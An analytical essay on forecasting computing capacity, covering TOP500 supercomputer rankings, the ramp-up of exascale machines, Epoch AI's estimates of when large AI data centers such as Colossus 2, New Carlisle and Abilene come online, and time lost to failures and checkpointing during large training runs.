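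The total has grown a lot since then, in large and irregular steps. According to TOP500, it rose from 14.99 EF in November 2025 to 18.73 EF in June 2026, and LineShine accounted for 59% of that rise. If Shenzhen, which installed LineShine in 2025, had submitted the same score that November, that list's total would have been 15% higher.

The TOP500 total was 19.57 EF in November 2026, only 4.4% more than in June, Tom's Hardware reported. The list had 27 new machines, the fewest in its history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports TOP500's explanation that memory and other components have become hard to get because large cloud companies are buying so many of them. That would make the slowdown a delivery problem, but it is also partly because owners of the new AI clusters mostly don't submit scores.

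### The fastest machine in 2022 and in 2030

In July 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked, *Will the United States have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022?* The question's background gave Frontier's schedule as delivery in 2021 and full user operations in 2022. Frontier was delivered on schedule, but full user operations started late, so ramp-up caused the whole delay. The final crowd forecast gave the United States a 58% chance, and Frontier did take first place on the June 2022 list. The crowd's uncertainty seems reasonable, given how close Frontier came to missing that list.

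Between February and April 2021, forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer* (2021) estimated the highest score on the November 2022 TOP500 list. The median was 1.34 EF, and half of the forecast lay between 1.06 and 1.58 EF. The actual score was 1.10 EF, so the median was 22% too high, but the result was within that range, near the low end.

Frontier now scores 1.353 EF, almost exactly the median forecast of 1.34 EF. This may be partly because the forecasters were right about the machine and wrong only about how long it would take to reach full performance. But some of Frontier's gain came from extra nodes, and the median could equally have come from people who disagreed about whether Frontier, Aurora or a Chinese machine would lead. Aurora's absence made no difference to the result, because its best score is still below Frontier's 2022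 score. Tianhe-3's absence may have mattered, since a submitted score in the upper half of its estimated range would have made up the entire shortfall.

A similar Metaculus question about June 2030 has not yet resolved. It closed to new forecasts in March 2025 with a median of 49.9 EF and quartiles of 20.1 and 113.9 EF. The record in November 2026 is 2.198 EF. To reach the median, it would have to rise 23-fold in a little over three and a half years, growing about 2.4-fold each year. It only doubled between June 2022 and June 2026.

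| Growth of the record from November 2026 | Top score in June 2030 (EF) |
|---|---|
| Doubling every four years (pace of 2022–2026) | 4.1 |
| 1,000-fold every 11 years (pace of 1997–2008) | 21 |
| Needed for the lower quartile | 20 |
| Needed for the median | 50 |

Even the fast growth behind the 2018 exascale forecasts would only just reach the lower quartile, so the median looks much too high. Ramp-up explains almost none of the gap, because Frontier gained only 23% and the gap is a factor of 23.

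Submissions could matter more, because the record could jump in a single list if a company ran HPL on an AI cluster much larger than Microsoft's Eagle and submitted the result before June 2030. Nobody would need to build a machine for the purpose. Eagle reached 561 PF with 14,400 H100 chips, about 39 TF per chip. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would score 3.9 EF, well above LineShine, and xAI's Colossus has more GPUs than that. A larger run would lose more speed to the network, but it could lose a third and still take first place.

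## How to estimate the exaflops delivered in a given year

A forecast of "10 exaflops in 2028" can mean the nameplate performance installed by then, the benchmark scores on a particular TOP500 list, or the computing users can get over the whole year. The Metaculus forecasts were about list scores, and Hyperion counted accepted machines. For the exascale machines in 2024, the largest of these three quantities was more than four times the smallest.

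Nameplate performance is the easiest to forecast, because the contract usually states it. It also overstates the computing that users get by the most.

TOP500 scores are measurements, but the list changes only twice a year and includes only machines whose owners submit results. According to The Next Platform, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and China's national laboratories boycott it. The list also relies on owners to report when they shut a machine down. In 2019 TOP500 removed Shoubu system B, a Japanese machine whose owner had shut it down in March without telling the organizers.

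The computing available to users is closest to what most people care about, but nobody publishes it as a single number. For one machine, it is

delivered exaflop-years = Rmax × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₂) / 12,

where Rmax is the machine's final benchmark score in exaflops and s₁ to s₁₂ are the shares of that performance available to users in each month. The total for a country or the world is the sum over its machines. Each monthly share is the product of three fractions: the nodes open to users, the hours the machine was up, and its speed relative to the final score. A one-exaflop machine that opens fully on July 1 and never goes down delivers half an exaflop-year.

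The formula uses the final score because an early score may come from a run on only part of the machine or with immature software. A new machine's final score isn't known yet, so it has to be estimated.

Even a mature machine's share is a little below 100%. ALCF reports that Polaris, one of its smaller machines, was available for 97.7% of all hours in 2024 and that jobs used 94.7% of the available capacity. If failures also waste 4.3% of the work, as Graziani and colleagues estimated for Frontier, about 89% of the machine's hours go into useful computing. That figure is reasonable for forecasting completed work, and about 95% to 98% is reasonable for forecasting the capacity offered to users.

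### First and latest scores

The next table compares the first and latest scores of the five exascale machines and four earlier ones: Fugaku, Frontier's predecessor Summit, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Months are counted between the lists' publication dates, because the June lists of 2022 and 2024 came out in May. The last column shows how much the number of nodes or cores grew between the two scores.

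| Machine | First score (PF) | Latest score (PF) | Ratio | Months between | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 (Jun 2026) | 2,198 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| El Capitan | 1,742 (Nov 2024) | 1,809 (Nov 2025) | 1.04 | 12 | 3% |
| Fugaku | 415.5 (Jun 2020) | 442.0 (Nov 2020) | 1.06 | 5 | 5% |
| Summit | 122.3 (Jun 2018) | 148.6 (Jun 2019) | 1.22 | 12 | unclear |
| Frontier | 1,102 (May 2022) | 1,353 (Nov 2024) | 1.23 | 30 | 4% |
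| JUPITER | 793.4 (Jun 2025) | 1,000 (Nov 2025) | 1.26 | 5 | 23% |
| Leonardo | 174.7 (Nov 2022) | 241.2 (2024) | 1.38 | 18 to 24 | 25% |
| Aurora | 585.3 (Nov 2023) | 1,012 (May 2024) | 1.73 | 6 | 70% |
| LUMI | 151.9 (May 2022) | 379.7 (Nov 2023) | 2.50 | 18 | 148% |

The median ratio is 1.23 and the mean is 1.38. LUMI has the highest ratio because it grew in stages. Its core count exactly doubled between its first two scores and then grew by another 24%, according to TOP500's *LUMI* page. TOP500's *November 2022* (2022) describes the doubling as a major upgrade. LUMI's speed per core rose by less than 1% over the whole period.

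Fugaku is a milder case. RIKEN (2020), the Japanese research institute that runs it, reported that Fugaku's first score came from 152,064 of an eventual 158,976 nodes. The machine's speed per node rose by less than 2% afterwards.

Forecasters should therefore separate growth in size from growth in speed per node. Growth in size depends on the delivery schedule, which is often public, so it would be a mistake to apply LUMI's ratio to a machine that will arrive all at once. The median rise in speed per node is only about 2%. Frontier gained 18% and Leonardo about 11%, though Leonardo's figure relies on listed core counts, which don't always match the nodes that ran. Summit may have gained as much as 22%. That figure assumes its node count stayed at 4,356, which TOP500 (2018) gave at its debut and later editions repeat. The core count on the 2019 list corresponds to 4,608 nodes, which would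 make the gain smaller.

### How far to trust nine machines

If a tenth machine came from the same population as these nine, it would be equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking by ratio. It would have a 10% chance of a ratio above LUMI's 2.50 and a 20% chance of one above Aurora's 1.73. Nine machines are too few for much more precise estimates.

Even those odds hold only if the nine machines are independent, and they aren't. HPE helped build four of them, and LUMI uses the same AMD chips as Frontier. The table also covers only very large machines, most of which were the first or second of their kind. TOP500's *November 2018* (2018) reports that Sierra, Summit's smaller sister machine at Livermore, went from 71.6 to 94.6 PF in its first five months, a ratio of 1.32, which is higher than Summit's.

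Machines that are still improving bias the table downwards, because their ratios can rise but not fall. The June 2025 list had four exascale or near-exascale machines whose ramp-up could be measured (Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and JUPITER). El Capitan and JUPITER each had a ratio of 1.00, and the median of the four was 1.11. Five months later, both had submitted new scores and the median had risen to 1.24.

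The mean ratio rises from 1.38 to 1.45 without LineShine and JUPITER, the two machines that have been on the list for less than two years. The median stays at 1.23, so it is the better summary.

The ratios are also too low for machines whose operators submitted late or, like Argonne, stopped submitting.

### Aurora in 2024

Aurora's last blade was installed by June 2023, so 2024 was its first full calendar year as a complete machine. The table shows four ways to count the exaflops it delivered that year.

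| Method | Calculation | Exaflop-years |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate | 1.98 × 12/12 | 1.98 |
| List scores | 0.585 × 4.5/12 + 1.012 × 7.5/12 | 0.85 |
| Early users, assuming 10% of the machine all year | 1.012 × 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Open to all users | 1.012 × 0 | 0 |

The list-score figure uses Aurora's 585 PF score until mid-May, when the new list came out, and 1.012 EF for the remaining seven and a half months. The result is 43% of the nameplate figure. Using the final score for the whole year would give 1.01 exaflop-years, so the partial first score accounts for only a small part of the difference. Most of the difference comes from the permanent gap between Aurora's peak and its HPL speed.

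The difference between the list scores and the time open to users matters more. ALCF describes a year of validation, verification and scale-up work to prepare for acceptance. Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers* reports that for well over half a year after the exascale score, only select researchers could use the machine. Argonne has not published how much of the machine they had, so the 10% in the table is an assumption. But even half of the machine for the whole year would give 0.51 exaflop-years, well below the list-score figure.

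Aurora opened in late January 2025. If it was then up as often as Polaris, it delivered about 0.92 exaflop-years that year, compared with almost none in 2024, while its benchmark score stayed at 1.012 EF. Anyone who used the TOP500 list to estimate how much exascale computing American scientists gained in 2024 would have counted Aurora about a year too early.

### El Capitan in 2025

El Capitan did much better in 2025, its first full calendar year after installation. Its nameplate for the year was 2.76 exaflop-years, including the slight expansion that appeared on the November list. The list scores give 1.742 × 10.5/12 + 1.809 × 1.5/12 = 1.75 exaflop-years, or 64% of nameplate.

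Time open to users is harder to estimate because the machine moved to a classified network in March and Livermore doesn't publish when weapons work began. If the whole machine was available from April 1, it delivered 1.809 × 9/12 = 1.36 exaflop-years. If the work began on July 1, it delivered 0.90 exaflop-years. Even the lower figure is about a third of nameplate, whereas Aurora had delivered nothing at the same stage.

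### Forecasting a planned machine

The same calculation works for a machine that doesn't exist yet, with a probability distribution in place of each known number. Suppose a laboratory announces a machine with a peak of 3 EF and expects its last cabinet at the end of April 2028. A forecaster wants to estimate the machine's score on the November 2028 list and how much computing it will deliver in 2029.

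| Input | Values and probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Last cabinet | On time 50%, 6 months late 30%, 12 months late 20% | Judgment |
| HPL efficiency | 81% (40%), 65% (40%), 51% (20%) | The five exascale machines |
| First score as a share of the final one | 57%, 81% or 97%, a third each | The nine machines above, in three groups |
| Score ready within six months of the last cabinet | Yes 67%, no 33% | Aurora and El Capitan made it, Frontier didn't |
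| Opening to users | 11 months after the last cabinet 33%, 18 months 67% | El Capitan, if it opened in April 2025; Frontier and Aurora |

The delivery probabilities are the weakest input and may be too high. Frontier's last cabinet was three months late, and Aurora's last blade was installed about two years after the date set in 2019.

The cutoff for the November 2028 TOP500 list is November 1, six months after the planned delivery, so the machine appears on that list only if it arrives on time and has a score ready within six months. The chance of both is 0.50 × 0.67, or about 33%. If it appears, its score is the peak times the efficiency times the first-score share. The nine combinations range from 0.87 to 2.36 EF, with a median of about 1.6 EF. This three-exaflop machine will therefore most likely contribute nothing to the November 2028 list, and its expected contribution is 0.54 EF.

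A machine that misses the cutoff for the November list, even by a week, has to wait until the following summer's list. Forecasts for a particular list should therefore treat the cutoff as a hard threshold, because a two-week delay can have the same effect as a six-month one.

The first-score share isn't needed to estimate the computing delivered in 2029, because users don't depend on the list. The average final score is 3 × 0.686 = 2.06 EF, and the next table assumes that the machine is available 95% of the time once it opens.

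| Outcome | Probability | Months open in 2029 | Exaflop-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, opens after 11 months | 17% | 9 | 1.47 |
| On time, opens after 18 months | 33% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 6 months late, opens after 11 months | 10% | 3 | 0.49 |
| All other cases | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.40 exaflop-years, 13% of nameplate, in a year that begins eight months after the planned delivery. That exact outcome is unlikely, because there is a 40% chance of zero and a one-in-six chance of about 1.5. In that best case, the spread in efficiency alone gives a range of 1.1 to 1.7. Publishing only the average therefore leaves out most of the useful information.

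Changing one input at a time shows which matter most:

| Change | Average exaflop-years in 2029 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Efficiency certain to be 80% | 0.47 |
| Delivery certain to be on time | 0.71 |
| Opening certain to take 11 months | 0.88 |

For a forecast this close to delivery, researching when the laboratory will open the machine is therefore much more useful than researching its chips. For a 2032 forecast, researching the chips would be more useful, because the machine would almost certainly be open and its output would depend mostly on efficiency.

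The table treats delivery and opening as independent, but they probably aren't. A machine with a new chip and a new supplier may well arrive late and then take longer to settle, as Aurora did. If all the quick openings happened to machines that arrive on time, the overall share of quick openings would stay at a third, but the chance of zero computing in 2029 would rise from 40% to 50% and the average would rise from 0.40 to 0.54 exaflop-years. With more than a few inputs, it is easier to have a computer draw thousands of random cases, but the draws must also link related inputs, or they will produce too many middling results.

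### When a few machines make up the total

Forecasts of total exascale computing are less reliable than forecasts that add up many machines, where late arrivals usually offset early ones. In 2024, the total for the three listed exascale machines depended almost entirely on how the forecaster counted two of them.

| Exaflop-years in 2024 | Nameplate | List scores | Open to all users |
|---|---|---|---|
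| Frontier | 2.06 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Aurora | 1.98 | 0.85 | 0 |
| El Capitan | 1.60 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Total | 5.64 | 2.29 | 1.27 |

The nameplate figure for El Capitan counts the seven months after its last blades arrived. Frontier's figure for users assumes 96% of the nodes in its final run and the same uptime as Polaris. It is slightly higher than Frontier's list figure because the formula applies the speed measured in November to the whole year. If the better software reached users only late in the year, the true figure is closer to 1.2.

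If Aurora had opened on January 1, 2024, the 2024 total for users would have been about 2.26 exaflop-years instead of 1.27, an increase of 78%.

New capacity on the TOP500 also arrives unevenly. The Next Platform calculated that the 45 machines new to the list in November 2025 had a combined peak of 1.48 EF, and that the list had gained nearly three times as much a year earlier. El Capitan supplied more than 60% of that earlier gain. In June 2018 the list's combined score rose from 845 PF to 1,220 PF, and the first scores of Summit and Sierra equaled about half of the rise.

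A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose each planned machine *i* has a final score Rᵢ and an independent probability *q* of being open in the year in question. The average total is then *q* × ΣRᵢ, and its standard deviation is √(*q*(1 − *q*) × ΣRᵢ²). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative uncertainty:

√((1 − *q*) / (*q* × N)), where N = (ΣRᵢ)² / ΣRᵢ².

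N is the effective number of machines, which equals the actual number if they are all the same size and is smaller if a few are much larger than the rest. For five machines with the scores of today's exascale systems, N is 4.5. If each had a 50% chance of being open, the total would have an uncertainty of 47%. For 500 equal machines with the same chance, the uncertainty would be 4.5%.

Assuming that delays are independent is again optimistic. A shortage of memory chips, like the one TOP500 blamed for the record-low number of new machines in November 2026, delays several machines at once, and the effective number of independent machines is then closer to one than to five.

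## How AI data centers come online: Colossus, New Carlisle and Abilene

AI data centers open one building at a time, and their owners rarely publish benchmark scores or acceptance dates. Much of what the public knows about their progress comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks them through satellite images, permits and company statements. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives Epoch's November 2025 forecasts of the month in 2026 when each of five large sites would reach one gigawatt (GW) of power. According to Epoch's later figures, all five sites missed their forecast dates.

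Three of the five have well-documented histories. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, near its earlier Colossus 1. Amazon built the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, as part of OpenAI's Stargate project.

### How Epoch sizes and dates a site

Nearly all the electricity that chips draw becomes heat, so Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from the cooling equipment outside it. Its *Methodology* describes a model that estimates a cooling unit's capacity from the size and number of its fans, which are visible in the sharpest satellite images. Epoch uses that capacity to estimate IT power, the power available to servers, network and storage. Total facility power also includes cooling and lighting. Epoch usually assumes this is 1.2 times the IT power at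 the big cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere.

Epoch's power estimates are more reliable when a company discloses its chips, because Epoch can calculate the power from them. According to a SpaceX stock market filing, the first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts (MW) of computing power. Epoch adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power, or about 335 MW for the whole facility. Each processor has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so the cluster counts as 278,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

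Most owners don't disclose their chips, so Epoch AI infers the likely type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. The one-quarter deployment lag affects the estimated chip type but not a building's opening date. Epoch also inferred that Abilene's third and fourth buildings hold Nvidia's newer B300 chips, partly because those buildings have slightly larger chillers.

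Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch waits for evidence that it has arrived. A permit or company statement can give a better date, but some companies call a site "operational" when it starts drawing power, and others when its computing cluster is online.

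In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives New Carlisle a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order could easily be wrong. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis, another tracker, ranked New Carlisle fourth when Epoch had it reaching a gigawatt first. Epoch calls its dates approximate but gives no range for them.

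An H100e total is a theoretical figure, like Rpeak, and none of Epoch AI's totals has been checked with an HPL-style run. Epoch reports that average power consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, but that range measures how busy the sites are rather than how fast they compute.

The next table lists the main steps at the three sites and the evidence for each date. The data come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

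| Site | Date | H100e | IT power (MW) | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Oct 19, 2025 | 278,000 | 239 | Company filing, images |
| | Apr 6, 2026 | 556,000 | 490 | Company filing, images |
| | Jun 15, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | Company filing, cooling and power equipment |
| New Carlisle | Jun 23, 2025 | 300,000 | 398 | Roofs finished over 5 months earlier |
| | Dec 23, 2025 | 471,000 | 626 | Roofs finished over 7 months earlier, images |
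| | Mar 23, 2026 | 686,000 | 910 | Pace of earlier buildings |
| | Oct 19, 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 | Five months after the roofs, plus four more |
| Abilene | Sep 26, 2025 | 127,000 | 103 | Company announcement, image |
| | Dec 24, 2025 | 255,000 | 206 | Regulatory filing, images |
| | May 23, 2026 | 509,000 | 412 | Oracle post, plus one month |
| | Sep 10, 2026 | 764,000 | 618 | Oracle earnings call |
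| | Nov 1, 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 | Pace of an earlier building |

### Colossus: more chips than cooling

xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, the first 25,000 H100e to August 11 and the first 100,000 to September 2. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put the construction time at 122 days.

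According to xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the company then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Counting from September 2, it would have finished in early December. Epoch says the cluster reached 200,000 GPUs eleven weeks later, on February 17, 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Both dates could be right if xAI's date refers to GPUs in place and Epoch's to GPUs in use.

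Usable capacity can also fall. In July 2025, xAI added 30,000 newer GPUs, which brought Colossus 1 to 276,000 H100e. By mid-September it had removed some of the chillers while still building large cooling towers, and a new substation didn't appear to be connected yet. Epoch judged that a quarter of the capacity wasn't usable and cut its estimate to 209,000 H100e, though the GPUs were presumably still there. It restored the estimate about seven weeks later, in November.

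In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check Epoch's estimates. Quartz (2026) reported the companies' figures as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, close to Epoch's estimates of 340 MW and about 230,000 GPUs.

At Colossus 2, xAI started clearing land in February 2025 and had its first cluster running by October. In January 2026 Musk announced the launch of the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. Epoch found only about 350 MW of cooling at the site, which xAI had advertised as having 550,000 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The SpaceX filing implies about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 550,000 GPUs would need 1,050 MW, and 350 MW of cooling could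 support at most 183,000.

By June the site had about 440,000 GPUs, 80% of the advertised number. Its IT power of 946 MW implies a facility power of about 1.3 GW, still short of what Musk had promised for April. The June figure relies on the filing, which described the last 220,000 GPUs as the next phase of expansion. The cooling equipment that Epoch could see would support about 850 MW, which is less than 946 MW but well within the method's error.

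### New Carlisle: a fifth of the plan, "fully operational"

Epoch can't count fans at New Carlisle, because Amazon cools the buildings directly with air and has no external cooling units there. Epoch relies more on when the roofs were finished. It estimates that the first seven buildings came online on June 23, 2025, because by then all their roofs had been finished for more than five months.

Other sources give different dates for the same seven buildings. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that they were running within seven months of September 2024, or by about April 2025. The head of Amazon's cloud business did not confirm until October 2025 that about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. The date is therefore uncertain by up to six months, even though the site's opening drew a lot of attention.

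DataCenterNews also reported that the campus became "fully operational" that October. It then had 398 MW of IT power, 21% of the 1,925 MW now planned, so the phrase must refer to the phase that Amazon had finished. Four more buildings followed in December and five in March 2026. In February, some generators at the March buildings still looked incomplete. Epoch doesn't expect the final 14 buildings until 2028.

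New Carlisle also shows why gigawatts are a poor measure of computing. It uses about 1.27 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2, because its Trainium2 chips perform fewer 8-bit operations per watt. In November 2026, New Carlisle ranked first in IT power but third in H100e, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene.

### Abilene: four buildings or two

Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and on September 30 the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase, which consists of two buildings, was live. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts both buildings as live on the basis of that announcement, which would put them in operation 12 months after the walls started going up. But a satellite image from September 26 still showed trucks and construction equipment at the second building. Epoch counted only the first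 building as operational in September and dated the second to late December. Counting both from September would have overstated the site's capacity by a factor of two for three months.

Epoch made the same mistake at Abilene the following spring. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated that four of the eight buildings were already operational. On April 22, 2026, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, which corresponds to only two buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch then moved its estimated dates for the third and fourth buildings to late May, and for the last two from July to November. The buildings had looked complete from above on March 24, and the main hint that they weren't operating was that fewer cars were parked next to them.

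Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, which matches the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. This is the best-documented step at any of the three sites. Epoch assumes that "delivered" means the chips are installed and ready to use. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so the total of 1,019,000 H100e for November is still a projection from the pace of an earlier building.

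### From a finished roof to a working cluster

The images are frequent enough to test the 150-day rule on four buildings. One is at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, which Epoch AI describes in *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

| Building | Roof finished in image of | Estimated start of operation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle 11 | May 10, 2025 | Dec 23, 2025 | 227 |
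| New Carlisle 16 | Sep 26, 2025 | Mar 23, 2026 | 178 |
| Abilene 4 | Sep 26, 2025 | May 23, 2026 | 239 |
| Fairwater Atlanta 4 | Oct 14, 2025 (almost) | Jun 14, 2026 | 243 |

All four took longer than 150 days, and the median is 233. Both sets of dates are rough, because a roof may have been finished weeks before the satellite photographed it, and a building may have been running before Epoch had evidence of it. Abilene is the firmest case, because Oracle's April post implies that Building 4 still wasn't running 208 days after a satellite image showed its finished roof.

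Some of this time goes into getting the computers to work after the power is on. Technicians connect each rack to power and cooling, then run the chips at full load, a step called burn-in, so that weak parts fail before customers start using them. They test the network links, replace whatever fails and run test jobs on larger and larger groups of machines. Some faults appear only at full scale, like the one that made Frontier's power use drop every four minutes.

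Rack-scale systems probably make this harder. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs into one server that fills a rack, while a typical H100 server has eight. If one GPU in a hundred arrived with a fault, 52% of the racks would contain at least one faulty GPU, compared with 8% of the eight-GPU servers. Abilene's first building has about 50,000 GPUs, or 700 racks, so technicians would have to repair about 360 racks to get every GPU working. The 1% is only an illustration, and cables, pumps and switches can fail too.

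Site records suggest that Abilene's first building took about three months to go from the first rack deliveries to full operation, or about eight racks a day. That fits the one-quarter deployment lag, though Epoch dated full operation to September partly because it judged three months to be long enough. The third and fourth buildings needed at least one more month, and probably two, after they looked complete.

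Building 4 at Fairwater Atlanta took longer. It appeared to have all its mechanical equipment in a February 2026 image, was apparently still being commissioned in mid-May and started work in mid-June, four months after the image. For OpenAI's planned site in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI allows six months between the end of construction and full operation. All of these intervals include waiting for racks or power as well as testing, so burn-in and repairs alone must take less time.

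They are still short by the standards of supercomputers. El Capitan took five months from its last blades to acceptance, and Frontier took 14. But an AI building counts as operational without passing anything like Oak Ridge's acceptance tests, and failures continue after training starts. An opening date in Epoch's data is therefore more comparable to Frontier's first successful benchmark run than to its acceptance.

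### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

Epoch's November 2025 forecasts were for total facility power, but its site pages now list IT power. The next table converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by Epoch's default ratios, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. Microsoft and Meta would normally get 1.2, but both use buildings that other companies developed, so the table gives a range from 1.2 to 1.4 for their sites.

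| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Estimated date | Facility power then | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1.09 GW | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 1.32 GW | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | None projected | 0.76–0.89 GW since June | – |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 (projected) | About 1.04 GW | 8 to 14 months |
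| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | 1.15 GW | 4 months |

Epoch made both the forecasts and most of the later estimates, so comparing them partly tests its method against itself. New Carlisle's March date, for instance, is based on the pace of earlier buildings. Abilene's miss is more certain, because Oracle's 618 MW in September implies 0.87 GW for the facility, still below the threshold more than a month after the forecast date.

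The forecast for Fairwater Atlanta was wrong mainly about size. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reported that the site began operations in October, which matches Epoch's date for its first two buildings. The other two followed in June 2026, three months later than forecast. But the four buildings have only 636 MW of IT power, and the facility's total power use would have to be 1.57 times that to reach a gigawatt. Epoch had called the site borderline, and the shortfall of 11% to 24% is within its usual error. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

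Prometheus, Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, missed by the most. Meta planned to launch a 1 GW cluster there in 2026, according to Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion-dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center*. Part of the problem was that Epoch had counted buildings outside the AI cluster. In April 2026, an industry expert told Epoch that five of the data centers and one of the weatherproof tents Meta uses for servers weren't part of the cluster, so Epoch cut its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

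The rest of the delay came from power. In June, Epoch AI still estimated that Prometheus had about 760,000 H100e as of late May, which would have made it the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for the same month, less than New Carlisle had. Many of the tents had looked complete, but they depend on gas power plants that weren't ready. Infrared drone footage from August 31 showed hot roof vents on four tents in one group of six, and turbines with 69% of the nearby plant's capacity were running. A satellite image of a finished tent can't show whether it is running, so the 150-day rule works worst at sites where the power arrives last.

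Epoch also forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026. In late November of that year, it listed 1.11 million, 79% of the forecast.

A longer default lag might have reduced the other errors. Adding 83 days, the difference between the 233-day median and the 150-day rule, brings the forecasts for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene to within about five weeks of the later estimates. This test favors the longer lag, because three of the four buildings used to calculate the median are at New Carlisle and Abilene, and xAI put Colossus 2's first cluster in an existing building. A longer lag would not have helped with Prometheus, where forecasters needed the power plants' construction schedule more than the age of the roofs.

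## Training runs on new AI clusters: failures and lost time

An AI data center can be fully operational and still lose a tenth or more of its training time to failures. Developers track this loss with effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on progress the run keeps. Crashes, restarts and repeated work reduce it. A second measure, model FLOPs utilization (MFU), is the share of the chips' peak speed that the model's arithmetic uses. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached an MFU of 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs with its MegaScale system. At that MFU, a run with 90% effective training time would do about half the work possible at the cluster's peak speed.

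### How one chip stops the others

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, groups of chips process separate batches of data and calculate gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each model parameter needs. The groups then combine their gradients and apply the same update, so they all start the next step with the same model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step takes about 20 seconds on 98,000 GPUs at Meta.

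If one GPU fails, the others wait for gradients that never arrive. The usual communication software fixes the list of participating GPUs at the start and can't drop one later, so the whole job has to stop. Restarting it means replacing the bad server, reconnecting every GPU and reloading the last saved copy of the model.

Bigger jobs fail more often, as bigger machines do. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) calculates that if each node fails once a year, a job on 16,000 nodes has about 44 failures a day. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably fail within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

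Some failures produce no error message. Foreman describes a training job on Aurora in May 2026 that ran for 37 steps and then stopped producing output. A monitoring program waited 30 minutes for output, then killed the job, swapped out a node and relaunched the job within seconds, so almost all the lost time went into detecting the failure.

Chips that return wrong numbers are harder to catch. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to just seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped above ten million. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that they needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs behind one such fault, and that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of these faults.

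### How often to save

A checkpoint holds the model's parameters, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into updates) and the run's position in the training data. The formula that Graziani and colleagues used for Frontier also gives the best interval between saves here, with time in place of node-hours. If a save stops the run for a time δ and failures come every M on average, the interval is

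τ = √(2δM).

Foreman measured a 23.6-second pause to save a 232-gigabyte checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model on Aurora. With a failure every three hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 23.6 × 10,800) ≈ 714 seconds, or about 12 minutes. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work then each take 3.3% of the time.

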